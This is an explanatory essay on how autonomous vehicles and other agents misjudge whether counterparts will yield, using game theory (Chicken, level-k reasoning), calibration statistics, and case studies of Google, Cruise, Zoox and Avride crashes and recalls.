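# Misjudging How Assertive Other Agents Will Be: Self-Driving Cars and Language-Model Agents

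## What it means to misjudge another agent's assertiveness

When two cars reach an unmarked junction from different roads at the same time, only one can safely cross first, so each driver has to guess what the other will do. A driver who guesses wrong may hit the other car, or may sit waiting for a car that has also stopped. Self-driving cars, also called autonomous vehicles (AVs), have to make the same guess. So do language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, when they haggle over a price or decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In each case, one agent predicts how assertively another will pursue what it wants, acts on that prediction, and bears at least part of the consequences if it is wrong.

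Assertiveness is an agent's tendency to press its own claim when two agents' aims conflict, for example by going first, holding out, or contributing nothing. Yielding means letting the other agent have what both wanted, and is usually called cooperating in games about sharing. The counterpart is the other agent, whether human or machine. A machine's "belief" is the probability on which it acts, and the term doesn't imply an inner life.

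Norm-following, or keeping to the rules of the encounter, is different from yielding. The Government of Ontario's *Driving through intersections* says that when two cars arrive together at a junction without signs, the driver on the left lets the driver on the right go first. A driver on the right who keeps going is being assertive and also obeying the priority rule. Article 18 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* contains much the same rule for countries that drive on the right, and lets countries that drive on the left choose their own. In Britain, The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns drivers about "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority". At these junctions, both pressing on and hanging back fit the priority rules.

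A driver who must give way still has some latitude. The treaty defines giving way as not advancing if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's site, 2016), so a driver may pull out if the other car only has to slow down a little. A driver can also break the rules by being too cautious, since Article 13 forbids holding up traffic by travelling abnormally slowly without proper cause.

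Predicting that another agent will obey the law differs from predicting that it will yield. People also overestimate how reliably others obey the law. The economist Crawford (2014) notes in *Behavioural Economics* that adults must teach children to look both ways before crossing a one-way street, which suggests that children instinctively expect drivers to behave sensibly.

### Chicken, priced in seconds

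Game theorists model the junction as Chicken, a game in which each player prefers to go while the other yields, and both do worst if both go. The name comes from a dare that Bertrand Russell described in 1959, in a passage reproduced in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Two people drive fast cars toward each other along the white line of a long straight road, and whoever swerves first earns the other's contempt.

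Pricing every outcome in seconds, as Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, do, puts delay and danger on one scale. The costs to one agent are these:

| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | 0 | C |
| Agent waits | d + s | d |

Here d is the delay from letting the other car pass, s is the extra time lost when both stop, and C is the loss from a crash. The table differs from the textbook game only in ranking stopping together below stopping alone, because two stopped cars must still sort out who moves. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) gives the usual ordering, in which two drivers who both swerve do better than a driver who swerves alone. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) makes the same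 choice as the table for a cyclist meeting an AV. It ranks a standoff below yielding to an AV that drives on, because after a standoff the two must play again.

Let p be the probability that the counterpart yields. Going costs (1 − p) × C on average. Waiting costs d for certain, plus s in the fraction p of cases in which the counterpart waits as well, so d + ps. Going is cheaper when (1 − p)C < d + ps, which rearranges to

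p > (C − d)/(C + s).

The right-hand side is the go threshold, p*, above which going first is better than waiting. With d = 3, s = 2 and C = 100, p* is 97/102, or about 0.951, so an agent should go only if it is more than 95% sure that the other car will yield.

Chicken has two stable equilibria, one for each driver going first, and symmetric payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. The agent therefore needs evidence about its particular counterpart. According to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), the evidence at junctions without signals includes hints such as a car creeping forward or hesitating.

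An agent can misread that evidence in either direction. If it expects too much yielding, it sets p too high. For example, if it believes p is 0.97 when the true value is 0.90, it goes and loses an expected 0.10 × 100 = 10 seconds, whereas waiting would have lost it 3 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8. If it expects too little yielding, it sets p too low. If it believes p is 0.90 when the true value is 0.98, it waits and loses an expected 3 + 0.98 × 2 = 4.96 seconds, whereas going would have lost it 0.02 × 100 = 2. An error adds no expected loss when the believed and true values are on the same side of the threshold. An agent that believes p is 0.60 when the true value is 0.90 waits, which is still the better choice.

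The losses in the two examples are 5.2 and 2.96 seconds. In general, a wrong choice loses (C + s) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, so each percentage point of that distance loses the same amount of time on either side. But the true probability can lie as much as 0.951 below the threshold and at most 0.049 above it. Going wrongly can therefore lose up to C − d, or 97 seconds, against a counterpart who never yields, while waiting wrongly can lose at most d + s, or 5 seconds, against one who always does. The overbold agent in the example saves time in nine encounters out of ten but loses more than it saved in the tenth, whereas the timid agent loses a few seconds nearly every time.

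These results depend on C, the penalty for a crash. If C is only 10 seconds, the threshold falls to 0.583 and the worst losses are 7 and 5 seconds, which are nearly equal. At C = 1,000 the threshold is 0.995. Soni and Fox set the penalty at 100 seconds for their slow experimental vehicle, but they would expect people to use values more like millions of seconds for real collisions in traffic. At one million, an agent should go only if the chance that the counterpart fails to yield is below about five in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence about a stranger could support so precise a forecast. Real road users avoid this problem partly because they can start, watch and brake instead of making a single choice, which is why Soni and Fox use a version of Chicken played over many small steps. Only the ratios between the losses matter. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*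 (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory work that summed up each fitted model in a single number, the value of avoiding a collision relative to the value of saving time.

### Bias and overconfidence

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, of the drivers given a 90% chance of yielding, about 90% yield. Medical statisticians have distinguished the ways that forecasts fall short of this, and their distinctions also apply to traffic. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, separate bias, where forecasts are too high or too low on average, from overconfidence, where forecasts are closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports.

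The usual check fits a line on the log-odds scale. In the form given in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, it is

logit(actual probability) = α + β × logit(forecast), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Perfect forecasts give α = 0 and β = 1. A negative α means the forecasts are too high overall, and a β below 1 means they are too extreme.

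The agent that believed 0.97 when the truth was 0.90 could have either fault. Pure bias would fit with α = −1.28 and β = 1; pure overconfidence would fit with α = 0 and β = 0.63. The difference shows only in its other forecasts:

| Forecast of yielding | Truth if the agent is biased | Truth if it is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

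The biased agent expects too much yielding from everybody. The overconfident one expects too much from polite counterparts and too little from pushy ones. At a junction with a threshold of 0.951, its mistakes about pushy counterparts are harmless, because it should wait whether the probability of yielding is 0.10 or 0.03. The harm comes from its mistakes about polite counterparts. Its forecast already reaches 0.951 when the true probability is 0.87, so it goes whenever the true probability is between those two values, even though waiting would be better. When crashes are far worse than delays, overconfidence without any bias causes the same kind of accident as expecting too much yielding.

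The faults can also occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart disease model that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck, so its risk estimates were both too high and too extreme. They also explain that even a sound model, if fitted where a disease is common, overestimates risk where the disease is rare. Similarly, a model of yielding fitted in a city of patient drivers would presumably overestimate yielding in a city of impatient ones. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists the failure to adapt to different countries' driving cultures among the shortcomings of AVs at the time.

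A single bad outcome is usually weak evidence of poor calibration. When a well-calibrated agent puts the chance of yielding at 0.97, the counterpart should fail to yield about three times in a hundred, and the crash under investigation may be one of those times. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. If counterparts yield nine times in ten, collecting 200 who did not yield takes about 2,000 encounters. But if an agent put the chance of yielding at 0.9999 and the counterpart drove on, that one case is good reason to distrust the agent's forecasts.

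### Why behaviour does not reveal belief

An AV that stops at a junction where it could have gone may have expected a pushy counterpart, or it may have expected the counterpart to yield but given a crash a very high weight. An onlooker can't tell which from the stop alone. Solving the earlier inequality for C, the weight given to a crash, shows that waiting is the better choice whenever C exceeds (d + ps)/(1 − p). An agent that puts the probability of the counterpart yielding at 0.90 will wait if it treats a crash as worse than losing 48 seconds, and an agent that puts it at 0.98 will wait if it treats a crash as worse than losing 248 seconds.

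*Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* criticizes AVs for struggling to read signs of yielding, such as a waving hand or a car slowing down, which is a fault in belief. It also criticizes them for driving too defensively. That problem is harder to diagnose because it could come from poor forecasts or from the weight their makers deliberately gave to avoiding crashes, and the two causes need quite different repairs.

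Economists have faced this problem for decades. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) analyzes the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had attributed this to fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or caring equally about both payoffs) with three beliefs about which offers responders accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. For example, a selfish proposer offers half if they believe the chance of acceptance equals the share offered.

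In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the stronger result that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any set of goals fits that behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because very different explanations can be about equally simple. For example, a driver who wants to avoid crashes and chooses the best actions for that goal behaves exactly like one who wants crashes and chooses the worst actions for that goal. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to assume something about human planning that cannot be learned from observation.

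As long as conditions stay the same, a forecaster needs to know only how often a counterpart yields, not why. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict the person perfectly. But the reason for yielding matters when conditions change. If two drivers who usually wait learn that local drivers yield 98% of the time, the one who had expected others to be pushy and considers a crash as bad as a 100-second delay will start to go. The one who considers a crash as bad as a 1,000-second delay will keep waiting.

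Manski's remedy is to measure beliefs by asking people for probabilities. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this with a large representative sample of the Dutch population, combining proposers' choices in the ultimatum game with the probabilities they stated. If a self-driving car's planner computes an explicit probability that another agent will yield, its engineers can log it. An experimenter can ask a language model for such a probability, but the answer is itself more behaviour, and the model's choice may not depend on it.

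### When the counterpart is forecasting too

Researchers often represent a counterpart's beliefs with the level-k model, which goes back to work by Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in the 1990s. A level-0 player ignores what others will choose and may pick at random. A level-1 player believes everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player does the same believing everyone else is level-1, and so on (*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, 2026). In one game, players name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that models of this family often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium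 does.

Each level is a belief about other people, although the levels look like grades of intelligence. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) notes that the model usually assumes no real level-0 players exist, so they are best understood as something level-1 players believe in. Higher-level players' beliefs can also be false. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), a level-2 pilot treats the other pilot as level-1, whatever that pilot is really like. Every player above level 0 assumes the others reason less deeply, and *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) suggests overconfidence as one possible cause. A later variant distinguishes how far a player can reason from how far that player thinks the opponent will.

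In the junction game, a level-1 driver who expects the other driver to decide by coin flip puts p at 0.5, far below 0.951, and waits. A level-2 driver expects to meet that level-1 driver, is certain the other will wait, and goes. When two level-2 drivers meet, they collide, though both reasoned correctly from their beliefs. Engineers have built simulated drivers that reason this way.

Level-k reasoning stops the chain of "I think that you think" at a fixed depth. Camara and colleagues see no principled place to stop it, because each party may know that the other knows that it has been seen, and so on without end. The chain matters on the road because what people believe about a vehicle changes how they treat it. In Michieli and Badia's model, a cyclist who can recognise an AV and knows that it will always stop always rides across, but the same cyclist sometimes yields to a human driver. An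 AV that based its predictions on how cyclists treat human drivers would overestimate how often such cyclists yield to it.

An agent that accurately forecasts how assertive its counterpart will be can still lose out if the counterpart exploits that forecasting. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studies programs that take account of how their opponent learns. In two simulated games of Chicken, one program got the other to cooperate almost always while mostly refusing to cooperate itself. In the extreme version of this strategy, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the opponent can see it. An opponent who correctly predicts that the driver cannot yield then has no choice but to give way.

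The single probability p therefore combines two probabilities. The counterpart yields with probability q if the agent visibly goes, and with probability r if the agent visibly waits. Going then has an expected cost of (1 − q)C and waiting has an expected cost of d + rs, so the agent should go when q exceeds 1 − (d + rs)/C. With the costs used above, that threshold lies between 0.95 and 0.97 depending on r. Separating q from r barely changes the calculation, but it affects what the agent can learn. An AV that slows at every junction sees other cars take the gap, and records that drivers rarely yield. These observations measure r, but the AV's decision depends mostly on q, which it never observes, so its pessimism can persist through any amount of experience. An agent that expects too much yielding keeps going, and so learns that others yield less often than it expected.

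## Three self-driving cars that misread another driver

After three crashes in the United States, the company behind each self-driving car stated what its software had predicted the other driver would do. Google's software predicted that a bus driver would let its car in. Cruise's predicted that a speeding driver in a right-turn lane would turn right, and Zoox's predicted that a driver edging out of a driveway would keep coming. All three predictions were wrong, but only the Google crash fits the usual picture of a self-driving car that pushes in and hits someone.

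None of the companies published the probability its software had assigned to the other driver's behavior, so outsiders can only infer it. The accounts come mostly from the companies, which had an interest in making their cars' driving look sensible. The main outside evidence is video from the bus and a police finding that Cruise quoted.

The fullest records of the two later crashes are recall reports, which manufacturers file to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a safety defect. Cruise and Zoox had never sold the affected vehicles, so each recall amounted to a software update for the company's own fleet.

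### Google and the bus, Mountain View, 2016

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, often tested on El Camino Real, a wide road through Mountain View, California. Some right-hand lanes there are wide enough for two lines of traffic, so human drivers about to turn right keep close to the kerb to let others pass on their left. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) explains that the project had given its cars this ability only a few weeks before the crash.

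On 14 February a Google Lexus signalled a right turn and moved to the right side of its lane, passing cars in the same lane that were waiting to go straight. It stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, the Lexus let a few cars pass on its left, then began edging back toward the middle of the lane and hit the side of a public bus coming up from behind. Crowe (2016), in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus*, quotes Google's accident report to the state, which lists the car's speed as under 2 mph and the bus's as about 15 mph. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror about three seconds before the collision.

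The software had detected the bus and, according to Waymo, "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it". The test driver also expected the bus to yield and did not intervene.

The bus could probably have stopped. If it held a steady 15 mph, or 6.7 metres a second, it was about 20 metres back when the test driver saw it. A bus driver who took a second to react and then braked at 3 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 14 metres. The forecast therefore depended on whether the bus driver would choose to give way, and there were reasons to doubt it. Several vehicles had just driven past without letting the Lexus in. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the footage showed little more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it, so the bus driver would have had to open up a gap. And a car moving at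 less than 2 mph hardly looks as if it is moving. The software expected the bus to yield, but Google itself guessed that the bus driver had assumed the Lexus would stay put.

Letting the bus pass would have taken about five seconds, worth about four cents at $30 an hour, while the transit agency put the damage to the bus alone at $2,000 to $3,000. If the Lexus had faced a single choice between going and waiting, its go threshold would have been above 99.99%, even for a crash that hurt nobody. But a car at 2 mph can stop within a metre, so the Lexus could have pulled out a little and stopped again when the bus failed to slow. Continuing to act on the forecast while the bus kept coming may have been a worse mistake than the forecast itself.

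The test driver's agreement suggests that an experienced person found the forecast reasonable, but it also shows that a human supervisor offers little protection against an error that the human shares. Pritchard (2016), in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, reports that John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that the test driver should have stepped in. In the same article, Chris Urmson, the head of the project, accepted that the car bore some responsibility but called the matter "not black and white". The transit agency later concluded from the video that the bus driver was not responsible.

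Google replayed the incident and thousands of variations on it in simulation. It then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. Google did not publish how much it lowered its estimate for large vehicles, and it did not mention changing how the software responds when a vehicle does not slow down as expected.

### Cruise and the speeding Prius, San Francisco, 2022

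On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco, which means it was turning across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane meant only for buses and cars turning right.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) states that the company's software predicted the Prius would turn right. That turn would have put the Prius in the Cruise car's path as both entered the same side street. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped partway across the junction. The Prius left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the rear right side of the stationary car. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that people in both vehicles received treatment for injuries that Cruise described as allegedly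 minor.

Cruise's defence is that its car had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. A little algebra shows what that defence requires. Suppose the car can only brake or keep going, that braking ends in a crash if the Prius goes straight, and that keeping going ends in a crash if it turns. Let w be the probability of a turn, F the harm of a front-end collision and R the harm of a blow to the rear. Braking is better when wF is greater than (1 − w)R, which rearranges to

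w > R/(F + R).

If a front-end collision is three times as bad as a rear-end collision, the car should brake whenever the chance of a turn is above one in four. So Cruise may be right about the braking even if the forecast was poor. For the same reason, the braking is weak evidence of how confident the software was that the Prius would turn.

NHTSA described the problem as a fault in the software, which could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" when a road user suddenly changed course, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash* (2022). These are two separate failings, a wrong forecast and slowness to abandon it. Cruise called the recall filing voluntary and wrote that it had agreed to file "in deference to the agency's position", whereas NHTSA said that the law required it.

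The two accounts hardly differ on the facts, though. In the form's section on safety risk, Cruise conceded that a car with this software might neither predict such a move correctly nor react to it sufficiently. Cruise defends what the car did once it was already in the junction and short of good options, while NHTSA criticises the forecasting that helped put it there. Cruise also found that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. If so, the car had at least one option better than the two risks Cruise described.

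Cruise argued that the lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn. The police, in a passage that Cruise quotes, called the Prius the "party at most fault" because of its lane and its speed. But a driver can be at fault and still be predictable. The Prius driver was already 15 mph over the speed limit, which is some evidence that they were willing to ignore a lane marking too. The speed also made a turn less likely because a Prius still doing 40 mph close to the junction was running out of room to slow down for one. Slowing from 40 mph to 15 mph for a city corner takes about 46 metres at a firm 3 metres per second squared, and about 23 metres even when braking twice as hard.

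How much the other car's speed should have changed the forecast depends on numbers that Cruise didn't publish. Suppose that 95% of cars in the lane turn right, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that a car going straight is twenty times as likely as a turning car to be doing 40 mph at that point. For a car at that speed, the odds of a turn fall to 0.95 to 1, a chance of about 49%. With these invented figures, software that used only the lane would be badly overconfident, because it would still put the chance at 95%. The recall report gives no distances, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the evidence from the speed was by the time the Cruise car braked.

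Cruise first stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and shrank the area where the cars drove. On 6 July it released an update that improved prediction in conditions like these, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers the 80 vehicles that had been running the earlier software.

### Zoox and the car that stopped, Las Vegas, 2025

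On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox was in the right-hand lane of a Las Vegas road when a passenger car came out from the side and seemed to be starting a left turn across its path. According to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue across the road. Instead, the car stopped abruptly and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox described the damage to both vehicles as minor.

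The swerve explains how a pessimistic forecast led to a crash. The Zoox robotaxi steered toward the side the other car had come from, presumably to pass behind it, but the other car yielded and stayed in the space the robotaxi was heading for. In the simple junction game, the cautious move is to wait, which is safe whatever the other player does. Swerving behind a moving car is safe only if that car keeps moving, so it depends on the forecast as much as pulling out in front of a bus does.

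Braking can carry the same kind of risk when someone is following. In an earlier filing about two crashes in April 2024, Zoox reported that its software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist riding alongside and, four days later, for a motorcyclist it wrongly predicted it would hit. Each time, a motorcycle ran into the back of the Zoox vehicle. Cruise issued a recall in 2024 after NHTSA investigated rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars had braked hard for road users approaching fast from behind. A car whose predictions about other people are too pessimistic can therefore cause crashes as well as delays.

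In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. It found "with simulation and analysis" that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It did not say why, but the most likely reason is that braking distance grows with the square of speed. The figures below assume that the software responds half a second after the other car stops, and that the robotaxi then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

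| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
| 35 mph | 7.8 m | 17.5 m | 25.3 m |
| 45 mph | 10.1 m | 28.9 m | 39.0 m |

If the other car stops 26 metres ahead, a robotaxi doing 35 mph stops just short of it, but one doing 45 mph hits it at about 30 mph. A wrong forecast that is only a nuisance at the lower speed therefore causes a crash at the higher one. The crash report lists a speed of 11 mph, which is presumably the robotaxi's speed near the moment of contact, after it had braked. Speed also makes the forecast harder to get right, because at 45 mph the robotaxi has to decide whether to brake when it is still 39 metres away and the other driver has given fewer clues about whether they mean to stop.

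Zoox's wording also leaves open the possibility that the prediction itself went wrong only at higher speeds, which could happen if the software's training data included few examples of creeping cars on fast roads. The company's response fits either explanation. Zoox halted all driverless operations after the crash. It resumed them on 10 April on roads with limits below 40 mph, a day before it confirmed the root cause. Updated software reached all the affected vehicles by 17 April, and the recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox said only that the update addressed the issue. The update may have made the forecasts less confident, made them change faster when another driver did something unexpected, as some planning methods do, or made the vehicle slow down earlier.

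The descriptions of the other car also conflict. In a public statement quoted by Quartz, Zoox described it as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, whereas the recall report describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches". NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) also describes it as approaching slowly. The car's speed affects how reasonable the forecast was. A car that pulls out of a driveway quickly will probably keep going, so a confident forecast would be fair. A driver who creeps forward may be about to pull out or may only want a better view, so software that treats creeping as a clear sign of either is overconfident.

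### Three different errors

| Crash | The software's forecast | What the other driver did | Type of error | Published repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Bus will slow and let the car in | Drove on | Expected too much yielding | Lower chance of yielding for large vehicles |
| Cruise, 2022 | Prius will turn right, as its lane requires | Went straight on | Expected a rule to be followed | Better prediction in similar conditions |
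| Zoox, 2025 | Car will cross the robotaxi's lane | Stopped | Expected too little yielding, with too much confidence | Unspecified software update |

The Cruise error is the hardest to place on a scale of assertiveness. The software's mistake was to predict what the Prius driver would do from the painted lane. It expected the Prius to come into its path, so it was not relying on the driver to yield. The driver could also normally expect priority, since a car turning left has to give way to oncoming traffic. A planner could estimate perfectly how often drivers yield and still make the mistake of trusting the lane marking.

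The Google forecast also relied on a kind of rule, because the stated reason for it was that the Lexus was ahead. Drivers may well respect the car in front's claim to go first when it is moving with the traffic, but that claim is much weaker when the car has been standing at the kerb while others pass.

Only Zoox used the word "confident", but all three cars acted as though their forecasts would come true, and each ended up in a position where it would collide if its forecast was wrong. The published accounts for Google and Cruise don't show whether the software was overconfident or was only moderately confident and weighed the risks badly.

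Some prediction faults have nothing to do with assertiveness. In 2023, NHTSA recorded another Cruise recall for software that could mispredict how articulated vehicles such as bendy buses move, whatever their drivers intended.

### What one crash can show about calibration

A correct 95% forecast will still be wrong one time in twenty, on average. If a planner gives a group of drivers a 95% chance of yielding and one of them doesn't yield, its engineers may want to know whether the true figure is only 90%. A failure is twice as likely at 90% as at 95%, so this one, taken alone, doubles the odds that the planner is wrong. But if drivers yielded in the nineteen earlier encounters, those count too. The chance of exactly one failure in twenty is 0.38 at 95% and 0.27 at 90%, so the full record slightly favours the planner's figure, by 1.4 to 1.

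Crash investigators usually begin with the failure, and their files leave out the nineteen uneventful encounters. A perfectly calibrated fleet that makes a million forecasts with 99.9% confidence will be wrong about a thousand times. After any of those errors, someone could truthfully write that the software had made a confident but inaccurate prediction. Zoox's phrase would be weak evidence of a fault if it rested on the crash alone.

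Zoox also reran the situation in simulation, as Google had done. Simulation can show what the software predicts when a car creeps faster or slower or stops sooner, and whether the robotaxi can recover. But engineers need data from real roads to know how often drivers who creep out of driveways then stop. A confident forecast that such a driver will pull out is unjustified if 98% of them stop, but sound if only 1% do, in which case the crash was bad luck.

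Cruise wrote that only one such incident had occurred in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. This suggests that such crashes were rare, but a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. The standard 95% interval runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to about one in 22,000. The count probably also mixes software versions. Cruise dates the recalled version from 13 May, three weeks before the crash, and each of the 80 cars would have had to make more than 70 of these turns a day to reach that total in three weeks.

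To judge whether the forecast was calibrated, we would need to know how many times a Cruise car met an oncoming car like this one and predicted a turn. Cruise didn't give that number. It counted left turns, but most of those involved no speeding car in a right-turn lane, so they didn't test the forecast that failed. One failure in twenty such predictions would be consistent with a calibrated 95% forecast. One in two would be worrying, while one in ten thousand would mean that even 99% confidence was too low. Cruise's figures also leave out any wrong forecasts that ended in near misses, which are just as informative about the forecast as crashes.

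One crash can still reveal that a plan had no way out. Zoox's swerve was safe only if the other car kept moving, and an engineer can establish that from a single replay without knowing how often drivers stop. A single crash is also stronger evidence about other cars when software is driving, because the whole fleet shares the fault. Zoox estimated that all 270 of its vehicles had the defect. It is hard to say whether another person would repeat one driver's misjudgement, but identical software in the same situation will tend to repeat its mistake until somebody changes it.

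This gives companies a good reason to act before they have enough data to measure calibration. After a single collision with a bus, Google lowered its forecasts of how often large vehicles would give way. One collision is almost no evidence about buses in general, but if bus drivers do give way as often as the old software assumed, the updated cars lose only a few seconds each time. The change is justified mostly because that mistake would do little harm, and partly by the common-sense point that buses are awkward to stop and their drivers have little to fear from a car.

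### Comparable recalls in 2026

The closest match in 2026 concerns Avride, a company that tests self-driving cars in Texas with a human operator on board. On 6 May the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation titled *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). It cited 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into the path of vehicles beside them or directly into those vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects. NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

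In August, Avride acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, that its software could move a car into the next lane without appropriately yielding to a vehicle already there. The operator might then have too little time to take over. Human supervision had a different weakness in Mountain View, where the test driver was watching the bus but made the same judgment as the software.

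Sixteen crashes in a fleet of about 200 are much harder to attribute to bad luck than one crash. We still can't work out the software's calibration from them, because nobody has published how many lane changes the cars made, and a car that hits a stationary object hasn't misjudged whether another driver will yield. Avride gave the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Zoox used similar wording, but it described confidence in a prediction about another driver, while Avride described confidence in the manoeuvre. Avride's software may have expected the neighbouring driver to make room, as Google's did, or it may have misjudged the gap or given too little weight to avoiding a collision.

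Other recent recalls are less closely related to the subject. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, explains why its cars sometimes drove on past school buses that still had their lights flashing. A car that had stopped for a bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. The car was trying to make way, but it had misjudged what the bus driver wanted. Several 2026 recalls involve hazards other than drivers. The NHTSA (2026) letter on standing water covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles, the NHTSA letter on closed freeway construction zones covers 3,871, and the NHTSA letter on heavy smoke covers 105 from Zoox. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* also describes a Waymo recall for junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

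Between January and March 2026, Avride updated its software to restrict sideways movements and block lane changes whenever it identified a possible conflict. This repair did not depend on knowing what the software had expected other drivers to do, because such limits make a car less assertive whether or not its forecasts improve. They could also leave the car waiting beside drivers who would have let it in.

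## Level-k drivers at simulated junctions

Crash reports seldom show what a car's software assumed about the other driver. In a simulation, researchers can set each driver's assumptions about the others and see what happens when they are wrong. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections* (2018) did this for a junction without lights, and Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to road networks with dozens of cars in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*. The simulated drivers follow the level-k model introduced earlier. The aim was to simulate traffic in which engineers could test AVs before taking them onto real roads.

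### How the simulated drivers decide

Every quarter of a second, each driver picks one of six moves: hold speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard, turn left or turn right. The model caps speed at 5 metres a second, about 11 mph. A driver looks one second ahead, which means comparing every possible sequence of four moves, 6⁴ or 1,296 of them. It makes the first move of the best sequence and then plans again from the new positions. The best sequence is the one with the largest value of

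R₀ + 0.8R₁ + 0.8²R₂ + 0.8³R₃,

where each R is the reward for one step, a weighted sum of six terms:

| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 if the car's outline overlaps another car's | 1,000 |
| Road edge | −1 if the car crosses it | 500 |
| Separation | −1 if a larger box around the car overlaps another car's box | 100 |
| Lane | −1 if the car crosses into oncoming traffic or takes the wrong exit lane | 50 |
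| Distance | Minus the metres left to the target lane | 5 |
| Speed | Metres per second | 1 |

Only the collision and separation terms involve other cars. To calculate them, a driver must predict where those cars will be, and the prediction depends on the driver's level. A level-0 driver assumes all other cars are stationary. A driver at any higher level assumes the other drivers are one level below it, predicts what they will do from the current positions, and plans the best response.

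A level-0 driver will stop for a car that is already in its path, but it ignores one that is about to arrive. In effect it drives as if everyone else will give way, and Tian and colleagues describe it as aggressive. Level-1 drivers therefore give way and level-2 drivers go ahead, as they did in the simple junction game. A level-3 driver would be cautious again, so drivers do not become steadily more assertive as the level rises.

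Drivers above level 0 also treat their forecasts as certain. A level-2 driver sees the latest positions every quarter of a second, but it always plans as if the others were level-1. If another car fails to slow down, the level-2 driver predicts that it will start slowing now. Google's car in Mountain View may have made a similar mistake when it kept edging out in front of the bus.

### What happens when the levels meet

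| Drivers | What they expect | What they do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 and level-2 | Level-1 expects the other to push on; level-2 expects the other to yield | Level-1 waits, level-2 goes | Both get through |
| Two level-1 | Each expects the other to push on | Both wait | Deadlock |
| Two level-2 | Each expects the other to yield | Both go | Collision |

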